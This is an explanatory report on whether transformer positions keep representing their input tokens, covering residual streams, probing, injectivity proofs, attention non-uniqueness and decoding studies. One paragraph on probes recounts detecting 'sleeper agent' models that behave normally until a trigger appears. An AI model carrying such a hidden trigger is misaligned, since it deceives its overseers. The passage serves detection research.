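# Do Transformer Positions Keep Representing Their Input Tokens?

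## Positions, tokens and the assumption in question

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as a sequence of small units called tokens, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and revises all the vectors in a series of layers before it outputs a prediction. Each vector keeps its position in the sequence throughout, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, can conveniently name it after the token at that position. They name the fourth vector after the fourth token, for example, at both the first layer and the thirtieth. The name is accurate at the start. Whether it still describes the vector after thirty layers is an empirical question, but much interpretability work has assumed that it does.

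### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a fixed program that developers usually build before training, splits the text into tokens. Common words tend to get a token of their own, while rarer words are split into pieces that need not mean anything. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Tokens therefore often don't match words even at the input, and anyone who wants to point to the vector for a word often has to pick the vector for a fragment.

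The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, the embedding, for every entry in its vocabulary (about 32,000 entries for Llama 2, about 128,000 for Llama 3). Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the hidden state at that position before the first layer, and it represents the token by construction.

The running example in this report is "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Seattle". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) shows it as nine tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. Position 4 holds "le", which means nothing by itself, so it is a good place to ask what a deep-layer vector represents.

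### How one layer updates a position

Each layer changes a hidden state in two steps, and each step adds something to what is already there. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$ as it enters a layer. Leaving out normalisation (a rescaling of the vector before each step), as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, the update is

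$$h_i' = h_i + \text{Attn}_i(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i'' = h_i' + \text{MLP}(h_i').$$

The vector $h_i''$ then enters the next layer, which applies the same operations to it with its own weights. The series of hidden states at one position is called the residual stream.

The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector $q_t$ for the position it is updating, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each position it may draw on, all by multiplying hidden states with learned matrices. It compares the query with every key, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

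$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{tj}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i.$$

Here $s_{ti}$ is the score, $a_{ti}$ is the weight, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. $W_O$ is another learned matrix, which maps the average back to the size of the hidden state. The second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It handles each position separately.

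Normalisation and the MLP act on each position separately, so attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, with a proof checked in the proof language Lean, that a small change to the input at one position has no first-order effect on the hidden state at another unless a chain of attention links connects the two. The paper also proves that a very small attention weight does not guarantee that nothing important passed along the link. Hybrid models are an exception to the rule because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions.

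A head copies the current content of the hidden state at the source position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes heads as reading from one token's residual stream and writing into another's. If position 9 attends to position 4 in layer 20, it receives a transformed piece of position 4's layer-20 state, which may have little to do with the input token there, "le".

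The condition $i \le t$ in the formula is the causal mask. During training, a model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the following position. The mask also limits where information can collect. Position 2, "Space", receives nothing from "Need" or "le" at any layer, so the model cannot determine there that the text is about a tower in Seattle rather than "Space Jam" or a "Space Station". Position 4 is the first that can draw on the whole name. Feucht and colleagues give this as a likely reason why earlier work kept finding knowledge about a named thing at its last token. They add that the rule is not strict, because a model may already have enough to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff".

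Unlike later positions, position 1 can draw only on itself. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads attend to this position when there is no match elsewhere in the text, an early observation of what researchers now call attention sinks. Much of the older literature studied BERT-family models, which have no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other.

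### The persistence assumption

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) stated an assumption that many papers had left implicit, namely that a vector keeps its "identity", tied to the input word, through the layers. They listed three practices that relied on this assumption without justifying it.

- Researchers read attention between vectors as attention between words. If a head in layer 20 gives a large weight from position 9 to position 4, the usual diagram draws a line from "of" to "le", although both vectors are mixtures by then.
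- They sum the attention that a position receives over several layers or heads. The sum adds up attention to what may be a different mixture each time.
- They train classifiers on hidden states to predict properties of the word at that position, without checking how much of the word the state still represents.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) call this habit the "token continuity assumption" and describe it as still common in attention analysis, including in the pipeline they had set out to reuse. In their tests, hidden states were much less similar to their original embeddings by the middle layers. That alone is weak evidence that token information is lost, since a layer can rotate a vector without destroying what it encodes. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues could still recover most tokens with a learned linear map. A second result from Abdelhalim, Edinger and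 colleagues is harder to dismiss. Their attention diagrams still looked linguistically sensible after they shuffled the token embeddings or swapped positions, so a plausible diagram is poor evidence that its word labels are right.

Much of the disagreement about persistence comes from the word "represents", which covers at least three separate claims.

Recoverability means that some decoder can get the input token back from the hidden state. Brunner and colleagues call a hidden state $e_i^l$ at position $i$ and layer $l$ identifiable if there is a function $c$ with $c(e_i^l) = x_i$, where $x_i$ is the input vector at that position. In practice, they train a map from hidden states to input vectors, then take the input vector in the same sentence that is nearest to the map's output. The difficulty depends on the number of candidate tokens and the type of decoder. Picking "le" out of the nine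 tokens of the example is far easier than picking it out of a vocabulary of 32,000, and a powerful decoder can succeed where a linear one fails.

Contribution is the share of a hidden state that comes from a given input token. It needs a rule for dividing up credit, and the one that Brunner and colleagues introduced, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients. For input $i$ and the hidden state at position $j$ in layer $l$, the share is

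$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

For position 4, the formula gives a percentage for "le" and one for each of the other inputs. These percentages measure sensitivity to small changes, so a share of 20% does not mean that a fifth of the vector's coordinates belong to the token.

Information at a position is causally used if later computation depends on it, which researchers test by changing that information. In Hase and colleagues' experiment with the Space Needle sentence, the model initially gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding noise to the embeddings of the first four tokens cut this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies selected internal vectors from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating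 and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that restoring a hidden state at the last token of the subject typically had a strong effect, with exceptions such as "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive token was "Madame".

A strong effect at position 4 means that later layers use the information there, which is not quite evidence that the position still represents its token. If that information is "a tower in Seattle", the position matters a great deal, but its label, "le", is still wrong. A causal test of persistence has to alter the information about the token itself and leave the rest of the vector alone, which is much harder to do cleanly.

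Each of the three claims can be true or false regardless of the others. If a state kept a faint trace of "le" in a few coordinates that no later layer read, the token would be recoverable, but its contribution would be small and it would have no causal use. A state could also depend heavily on its own token even though a practical decoder could extract only the fact that the token was a word fragment.

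### What the common methods take for granted

Input attribution scores each input token by its influence on an output, for instance by measuring how strongly the output reacts to small changes in that token's embedding. This doesn't require any version of the persistence assumption, because the analyst knows what the input and output represent. Researchers need the assumption when they attribute an output to intermediate hidden states and then label each state with the input token at its position. That step relies on contribution, meaning that each hidden state must come mostly from the token it is labeled with.

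A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. It is usually linear, with the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ is a simple output function. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that the property is decodable, since a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Using a probe to predict the part of speech of the token at position 4 relies on recoverability, at least for that property. Even good accuracy does not confirm recoverability, because the part of speech can often be inferred from the neighbouring words.

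Many probes don't rely on any version of the assumption that positions keep representing their input tokens. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices of readout position: the last token, whose hidden state has attended to everything before it, and the average over all tokens of the response. Neither readout is meant to identify the last token. Nor is the one in a well-known safety result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, recounted by Barez and colleagues, on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers projected the hidden state at the final token onto a single direction, which they had computed from question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. The resulting score separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an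 AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random untriggered one.) The detector works if information about the whole prompt reaches the final position, and it would work just as well if that position kept no information about the final token itself.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder picks the active features, a decoder adds their directions back together, and training rewards a close reconstruction with few active features. Tokens play a role only when someone interprets a feature, usually by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for a common pattern. Interpreting a feature as being about the token where it fires assumes recoverability at that position. A feature that fires on "le" may stand for the tower, with "le" marking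 only the position where the feature is active.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector $v$ to hidden states as the model runs, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average hidden state on examples of one behaviour and subtract the average on examples of another. Researchers who add $v$ at chosen positions rely on causal use only in the limited sense that later layers must draw on those positions. They need to assume nothing about the original tokens unless they chose the positions by the words that stood there. In work on refusal, for example, researchers searched over layers and over the token positions after the user's instruction and kept the vector that performed best, so they didn't need to know what those positions represent. Activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another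 run, also gives a sound measurement without assuming that positions keep representing their input tokens, though interpreting the result as "the model uses the word X" may require that assumption.

### Why the assumption might hold, and why it might not

The best argument in its favour comes from the plus signs in the update. Unrolled over $L$ layers, the hidden state at position $i$ is

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_i^{(k)} + \text{MLP}_i^{(k)}\right),$$

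and the first term is the embedding of the token that entered there. No layer replaces the vector outright. Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to memory: once a layer has written something into it, the information stays until another layer actively deletes it. They also found that in models with large hidden states the embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, so later layers have room to add material without writing over the token. They were not claiming that a position goes on standing for its token, though. They avoid the word "embedding" for deeper vectors because they believe that the stream often sets aside space for information about other tokens, and they saw hints of heads and neurons that clear space by writing the negative of what they read.

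The main reason for doubt is the training objective. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-token offset in these models. The hidden state at position $i$ starts as the embedding of token $i$, but training optimises it to predict token $i+1$. At position 9 of the example, the vector starts as "of" and has to end up favouring "Seattle", although "of" is nearly useless for predicting it. The current token is more useful at position 3, where the input "Need" provides most of the evidence for the target "le". Lys and colleagues acknowledge that the current token helps with such local patterns and becomes a hindrance mainly where the prediction depends on distant text.

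Later positions also use information from earlier ones, which gives training a reason to keep each token readable for some layers. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small models locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This works only if the earlier positions still carry information about their tokens when the head reads them. The incentive to keep that information declines with depth and is gone after the last attention layer, where no other position can read the vector and it is used only to predict the next token. One would therefore expect persistence to be stronger in early layers than in late ones, at least in models with a causal mask.

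Hewitt argues in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that writing the residual stream as a sum implies less than people often assume. Elhage and colleagues had described the stream's "deeply linear structure", and others used this to justify tools that treat hidden states as sums of separable parts. Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in, and considers adding a vector $v$ at layer $q$. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, a later hidden state would change by $v$, or by some simple function of $v$. It does not, because every layer after $q$ receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly, mostly through the MLP and the normalisation, and partly through attention to other positions. All the later terms in the sum therefore change too. A network without residual connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs,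 with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest, so being a sum of this kind guarantees very little.

Hewitt aims the argument at steering, SAEs and the logit lens (a method that applies the model's final output step to a middle layer), but it applies equally to whether positions keep representing their input tokens. The embedding of "le" is a term in the sum, but we can't necessarily recover it from the total, just as we can't tell from the number 10 that it came from adding 7 and 3. A later layer may have subtracted the embedding, or the other terms may have grown so large that normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing. Hewitt grants that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions in which additions carry through to later layers, which would explain why the additive tools work as often as they do. Testing that hypothesis requires measurements on trained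 models.

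## Mathematical results on what a position's vector can contain

A hidden state is a sum, and different parts can add up to the same total, but it has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so two different inputs are unlikely to produce exactly the same one. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the causally masked type behind most current language models, almost surely gives every prompt its own vector at the last position. This establishes recoverability only in its weakest sense, that the vector determines the prompt, and does little to justify naming a vector after its token.

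### The injectivity theorem

Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final-layer vector at the last position of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. The theorem says that, with probability one over the random initial parameters,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts that fit in the context window, after any finite number $T$ of training steps. Mathematicians call a map with this property injective. The theorem requires a finite vocabulary and context length, at least one attention head per layer, initial parameters from a distribution with a density (such as a Gaussian), and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that near each point a convergent power series gives its exact value. Softmax, the common GELU activation and layer normalisation all qualify. The older ReLU activation, which has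 a kink at zero, does not.

The proof takes two different prompts and looks at the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2.$$

This function is real-analytic because all its parts are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, so we only need to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If they differ in the last token, we can switch off everything except the embeddings and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ earlier, we can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token there. Random initialisation therefore makes the two prompts collide with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many prompts, the probability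 that any pair collides is also zero.

The parameters still avoid collisions with probability one after each training step. A gradient step sends $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Outside a set of measure zero, this map stretches and bends the parameter space locally but does not flatten it, so it cannot map a region with volume into a set without volume. Someone could build a colliding model by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, but ordinary training would not produce one.

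Nikolaou and colleagues also searched six trained models for collisions. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors from 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web text and code. No pair was closer than $10^{-6}$, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. For two smaller models, they then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions.

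The theorem is about the last position, but it also applies to earlier positions because of the causal mask. The vector at position 4 of the Space Needle sentence is the same as the last vector of the four-token prompt "The Space Needle", so it too identifies all the tokens up to that point. For intermediate layers, von Strauss (2025) proved in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the map is either non-injective at every parameter setting or injective at almost all of them. For example, the map to the embeddings is never injective, because all nine-token prompts that end in "of" have the same vector at position 9 before attention adds information from other positions.

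### What recovering the prompt does and doesn't show

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. At position 1, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. It then repeats this search at each later position, running each candidate after the tokens already recovered. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $TV$ trials, and usually far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. The method tolerates errors in each vector of up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, whereas trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

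Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested the idea independently on GPT-2. Their variant searches over continuous vectors and selects a real token only at the end of each step. At its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5% of ten-token web prompts exactly, while the released SIPIT code recovered 100% in a separate comparison. The variant's errors clustered on frequent function words whose embeddings have many close neighbours. A wrong token also disrupted recovery at later positions, because each later step relied on the recovered prefix.

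That reliance on the prefix limits what SIPIT can show about persistence. At position 4, the algorithm already has "The Space Need" from the first three positions, and it uses the whole model to check which fourth token fits the vector, rather than reading "le" directly off it. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work.

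More importantly, injectivity does not tie a position's vector more closely to its own token than to the earlier tokens in its prefix. It implies that some function recovers "of" from the vector at position 9, which makes the vector identifiable in Brunner and colleagues' sense, but also that other functions recover "The" and "Space" from the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that injectivity gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation. It does rule out missing information as an explanation for a failed probe, but it gives no reason to expect that a successful probe has found the token in a form the model uses.

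### Limits from finite precision

The theorem is about real numbers. Von Strauss points out that floating-point parameters lie on a finite grid, where the argument about training no longer holds, and that clipping and low-precision updates can also break that argument. The grid has measure zero, so "with probability one" guarantees nothing about a model on an actual machine. The evidence about real models comes from the collision tests.

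If prompts are long enough, some of them must share the same vector. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar argument to bound how many output sequences a model can reach from prompts of a given length. Almost all of the prompts in such a count are gibberish, so the count is little help in estimating how often ordinary texts share a vector.

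Repetition can make vectors hard to distinguish much earlier. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached machine precision at around 50 repeated digits. More varied digits delayed this convergence, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart in a copying task. These results are compatible with injectivity because the vectors differ at every finite length in exact arithmetic, even when the difference is too small for the number format to represent. The prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled from ordinary text and code would rarely contain such long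 repetitions.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, raises the same problem. Let $m$ be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts in a test set, and $d$ the number of coordinates. Rounding each coordinate to a grid with spacing $\delta$ moves a vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so von Strauss's condition

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

guarantees that no two prompts merge. He rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. His grid was deliberately crude. It used one scale per layer, set by the largest value, so a few outliers could make it too coarse for everything else. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights only changes which model produces the vectors, whereas von Strauss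 rounded the vectors themselves.

### Information that exists and information that can be used

A stored vector can identify a prompt without being useful to a particular reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's standard measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they contain almost no information that anyone else could use.

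Their definition makes information depend on a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. For a hidden state $X$ and a property $Y$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

The second expression is the lowest average prediction error, measured by log probability, that any predictor in the family can reach when given $X$. The term with $\varnothing$ is the same quantity for predictors given no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the result is the most a linear probe could learn. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a vector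 that encodes a property in a highly non-linear way can score high on mutual information and low on the linear measure.

Shannon information can only stay the same or fall as data passes through a computation, but usable information can rise, as when someone decrypts a message. A linear probe's accuracy at finding the input token can therefore go up or down between layers even if the map from inputs to vectors stays injective throughout. If such a probe fails at layer 30, that shows only that the token is no longer linearly readable there. More expressive decoders may still find it, and studies with trained decoders measure how much they recover.

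Attention heads in later layers are also limited in what they can extract from a position's vector. A head's keys and values are linear functions of the normalised hidden state, so the head can't decode a nonlinear encoding of "le" before copying it. Testing whether a token can be decoded linearly is therefore a reasonable first test of whether attention could pick it up, although an MLP can do some of the decoding first.

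Information that is easy to read from a vector may still go unused. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, examined last-token vectors at the middle layer of ten models and compared the directions in which prompts differ with the 128 directions in which small changes most affect the loss. Those 128 directions accounted for about as much of the distance between neighbouring prompts as 128 random ones would, which is around 18% in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Most of the difference between prompts therefore lies outside the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive. The estimate is rough for the largest models, because Bell computed the directions from only 200 examples and they were unstable between halves of the sample. Sensitivity to small changes is also an imperfect measure of which directions a model uses, since removing all 128 in Mistral-7B barely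 changed the predicted probabilities.

### The causal mask and the word "bank"

Some information is missing from a vector however powerful the reader is. Consider two sentences, counting each word as one token:

- She walked to the bank and deposited a cheque.
- She walked to the bank and watched the river.

The word "bank" is at position 5 in both sentences. The vector there depends only on the first five tokens, which are the same, so it is identical at every layer. It may encode that the word is ambiguous, or that the financial sense is more likely, but it cannot encode which sense is right. A probe for word sense at position 5, tested on pairs like this one, cannot do better than chance.

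The word that settles the meaning of "bank", either "deposited" or "river", comes after it, so a model with a causal mask has to store the result at that word's position or a later one. An analyst who looks for the meaning at the position of "bank" will miss it, and one who looks at "cheque" may find information about a different word. In "She walked along the river to the bank", "river" comes first, so the vector at "bank" could encode the right sense. BERT has no causal mask, so its vector at "bank" can draw on the whole sentence whichever word comes first.

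The mask also determines how many paths lead from each token to a given vector. Barbero and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of the last vector to each input by a sum over paths that, at every layer, either stay at a position or move to a later one. In a 32-layer model, one path leads from "le" to the final vector at position 4, while 5,984 lead there from "The" at position 1. "The" need not dominate, because the residual connection gives extra weight to every step that stays in place, and each path from "The" includes at least one step that moves. The bound is also only an upper limit, derived by treating the attention weights as fixed, so each token's actual share has to be measured.

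### Why attention weights are not unique

Brunner and colleagues showed that in long texts, many different sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output from a head. This is a further problem for attention diagrams, and it would remain even if every position still represented its token.

Take one head and a text of $n$ tokens. Multiply each value vector by the head's output matrix and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $T$. If the row vector $a$ holds the attention weights at one position, the head's output there is $aT$. Each value vector has $d_v$ coordinates (the head dimension), so the rank of $T$ is at most the smaller of $n$ and $d_v$. The vectors $x$ with $xT = 0$ form the left null space of $T$, and the rank-nullity theorem gives its dimension:

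$$\dim \text{LN}(T) = n - \text{rank}(T) \ge n - d_v.$$

With 100 tokens and a head dimension of 64, the null space has at least 36 dimensions. Adding any vector $x$ from it to the weights $a$ leaves the output unchanged, since $(a + x)T = aT + 0$.

Attention weights must also be positive and sum to one. To keep the sum at one, the entries of $x$ must add up to zero, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least 35. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so adding a small enough multiple of $x$ keeps all the weights positive. For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an output of 2, even though the middle token appears to matter little in the first set and dominate in the second.

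In a causally masked model, $n$ counts only the tokens up to the given position. With a head dimension of 64, the argument therefore applies from position 66 onward and does not apply to the nine-token Space Needle sentence. The null space is very large in long prompts. At position 10,000, for example, it has at least 9,872 dimensions for a head of dimension 128.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how a head produces its weights. The scores come from products of queries and keys, so the size of the key vectors limits which weight patterns are possible, and the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. They concluded that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had implied, though they can still be non-unique. The objection matters for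 whether the model could have attended differently, but it matters less for explaining an output, because the part of the observed weights in the null space doesn't affect the output either way.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part, and called the remainder effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{\text{LN}(T)}(A),$$

where each row of $A$ holds the weights at one position. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared the two on five language tasks. Much of the attention to punctuation and to BERT's separator token disappeared, while attention to its start token remained. On one paraphrase task, the share of attention maps dominated by vertical stripes, where many positions attend to the same token, fell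 from 31.8% to 13.0%. A reader of the raw maps would have given separators a much larger role in the output than they had.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises effective attention because its weights can be negative or greater than one, so they no longer give the share of attention each position received. Brunner and colleagues had considered a version that keeps the weights as probabilities, but it no longer cleanly separates what affects the output from what doesn't. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues instead multiply each weight by the length of the transformed vector it applies to, which produces different results from raw attention even in short texts. Their method also finds that separators and punctuation contribute little, but it finds that the start token contributes little too, so the choice of correction affects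 the explanation.

Drawing a line from "of" to "le" in an attention diagram implies that the weight measures influence on the output and that the vector at position 4 represents "le". In a long text, the weight can fail to measure influence because part of it cancels out. Effective attention corrects for this, but it still assigns influence to a position and doesn't establish whether the vector there represents "le".

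## Decoding studies: reading the input token back from later layers

Researchers can use a decoder to test directly whether the vector at position 4 still encodes "le". They run text through a model, collect the hidden states at one layer, and count how often the decoder recovers each position's input token. Studies that seem to disagree often differ in how many candidate tokens the decoder chooses from, or in whether the researchers trained it for that layer.

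### BERT and the training objective

Brunner and colleagues ran 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, 21,723 tokens in all, through the 12-layer BERT-Base model. Their nearest-vector decoder used a separate linear map $W_l$ for each layer $l$ and compared vectors by their angle:

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_j \; \cos\left(W_l\, e_i^l,\; x_j\right).$$

The decoder succeeds if $\hat{\jmath} = i$. On sentences held out from training, it succeeded for 93% of tokens at the last layer. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network gave about the same success rate. Without any map, the raw hidden states stayed close to their input vectors up to layer 4, but the success rate of decoding from them directly fell steadily after that.

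The task was easier than the figure suggests, because the decoder chose from only 58 tokens on average. BERT also adds a position embedding to each token embedding, so a map that recovered only the position could often find the right candidate. Brunner and colleagues respond by citing Lin and colleagues, who found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Tokens remained identifiable in much later layers, so position is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

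They also trained maps to recover neighbouring tokens, and these did far worse, especially for distant neighbours and in deep layers. Injectivity guarantees only that some function could recover any of the tokens. The gap in accuracy between recovering a position's own token and recovering its neighbours is therefore better evidence for the persistence assumption, because it shows that BERT keeps the position's own token in an especially accessible form.

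But that form changes with depth. The map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, where maps trained on those layers did much better. The map trained on layer 12, though, worked better on most earlier layers than on layer 12 itself. So a decoder can fail at a layer where a different decoder can still read the token easily.

Untrained readouts are especially prone to this problem. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, took a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and looked up the vocabulary token nearest to each hidden state. At the position of "ashamed" in one review, the nearest token was "ashamed" through layer 9. At layer 10 it was second, behind BERT's separator token, and at layers 11 and 12 it was not among the nearest five. At the last layer, many positions decoded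 to "scenery", a word that does not occur in the review. Fine-tuning had adapted the last layers to classification, which may explain why the vectors there no longer resembled embeddings.

BERT's training objective, masked language modelling, is unusual in encouraging the model to keep representing its input tokens. Some input tokens are hidden or replaced, and the model is trained to predict the originals at the same positions. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) isolated the effect of this objective by training six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and initial parameters on masked language modelling, ordinary next-token prediction and translation. They then grouped the hidden states of frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters per layer and estimated how much a state's cluster revealed about its input token.

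In the next-token model, this information declined from layer to layer. It declined much less in the translation model, whose decoder depends on information about the source words. In the masked model, it fell at first and then returned in the top two layers.

The return of information about the input token in the top layers is weaker evidence than it seems that positions keep representing their input, because those layers are predicting the original token, which in ordinary text is the same as the input. When Voita and colleagues examined only positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the original rose. Prediction may also explain some of the 93% of input tokens that Brunner and colleagues recovered from BERT's last layer, although their success rate declined with depth and did not rise again at the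 top.

Clusters capture only the main differences between vectors, so the curves show what dominates a hidden state. A trained decoder might find much more. A second test supported the pattern without using clusters. Voita and colleagues mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of the words most similar to it, then checked whether each hidden state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. In the next-token model, the states for "is", "are", "was" and "were" became more mixed in deeper layers. Results from BERT are therefore a poor guide to models that predict the next token, which include nearly all current chatbots.

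### From the current token to the next one

In causal language models, researchers often decode hidden states with the logit lens, which computes

$$z_i^{(l)} = W_U\, \text{norm}\left(h_i^{(l)}\right).$$

The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each vocabulary token, and the largest entries of $z_i^{(l)}$ give the tokens that best match the hidden state. Some models use the same table for $W_U$ and the input embeddings. In those models, the lens can detect both the input token at a position and the token the model is about to predict.

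Lys and colleagues used this property to locate the shift from input to output in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. They decoded 1,000 sequences from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and counted a match if the right token was among the top five. Early layers mostly matched the input token, and late layers mostly matched the next token of the text. In the layers between, the decoded tokens usually had no meaningful relation to either. The shift occurred around layer 17, about two thirds of the way through the model.

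A match within the top five is a crude criterion, so they also measured where each hidden state lies on the line between the two embeddings:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \frac{\left(h_i^{(l)} - e_{\text{in}}\right) \cdot \left(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}}\right)}{\lVert e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}} \rVert^2}.$$

This value is 0 at the input token's embedding and 1 at the next token's. At position 9 of the Space Needle sentence, it would start at 0, for "of", and should move towards 1, for "Seattle". Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 showed the same kind of transition at different depths.

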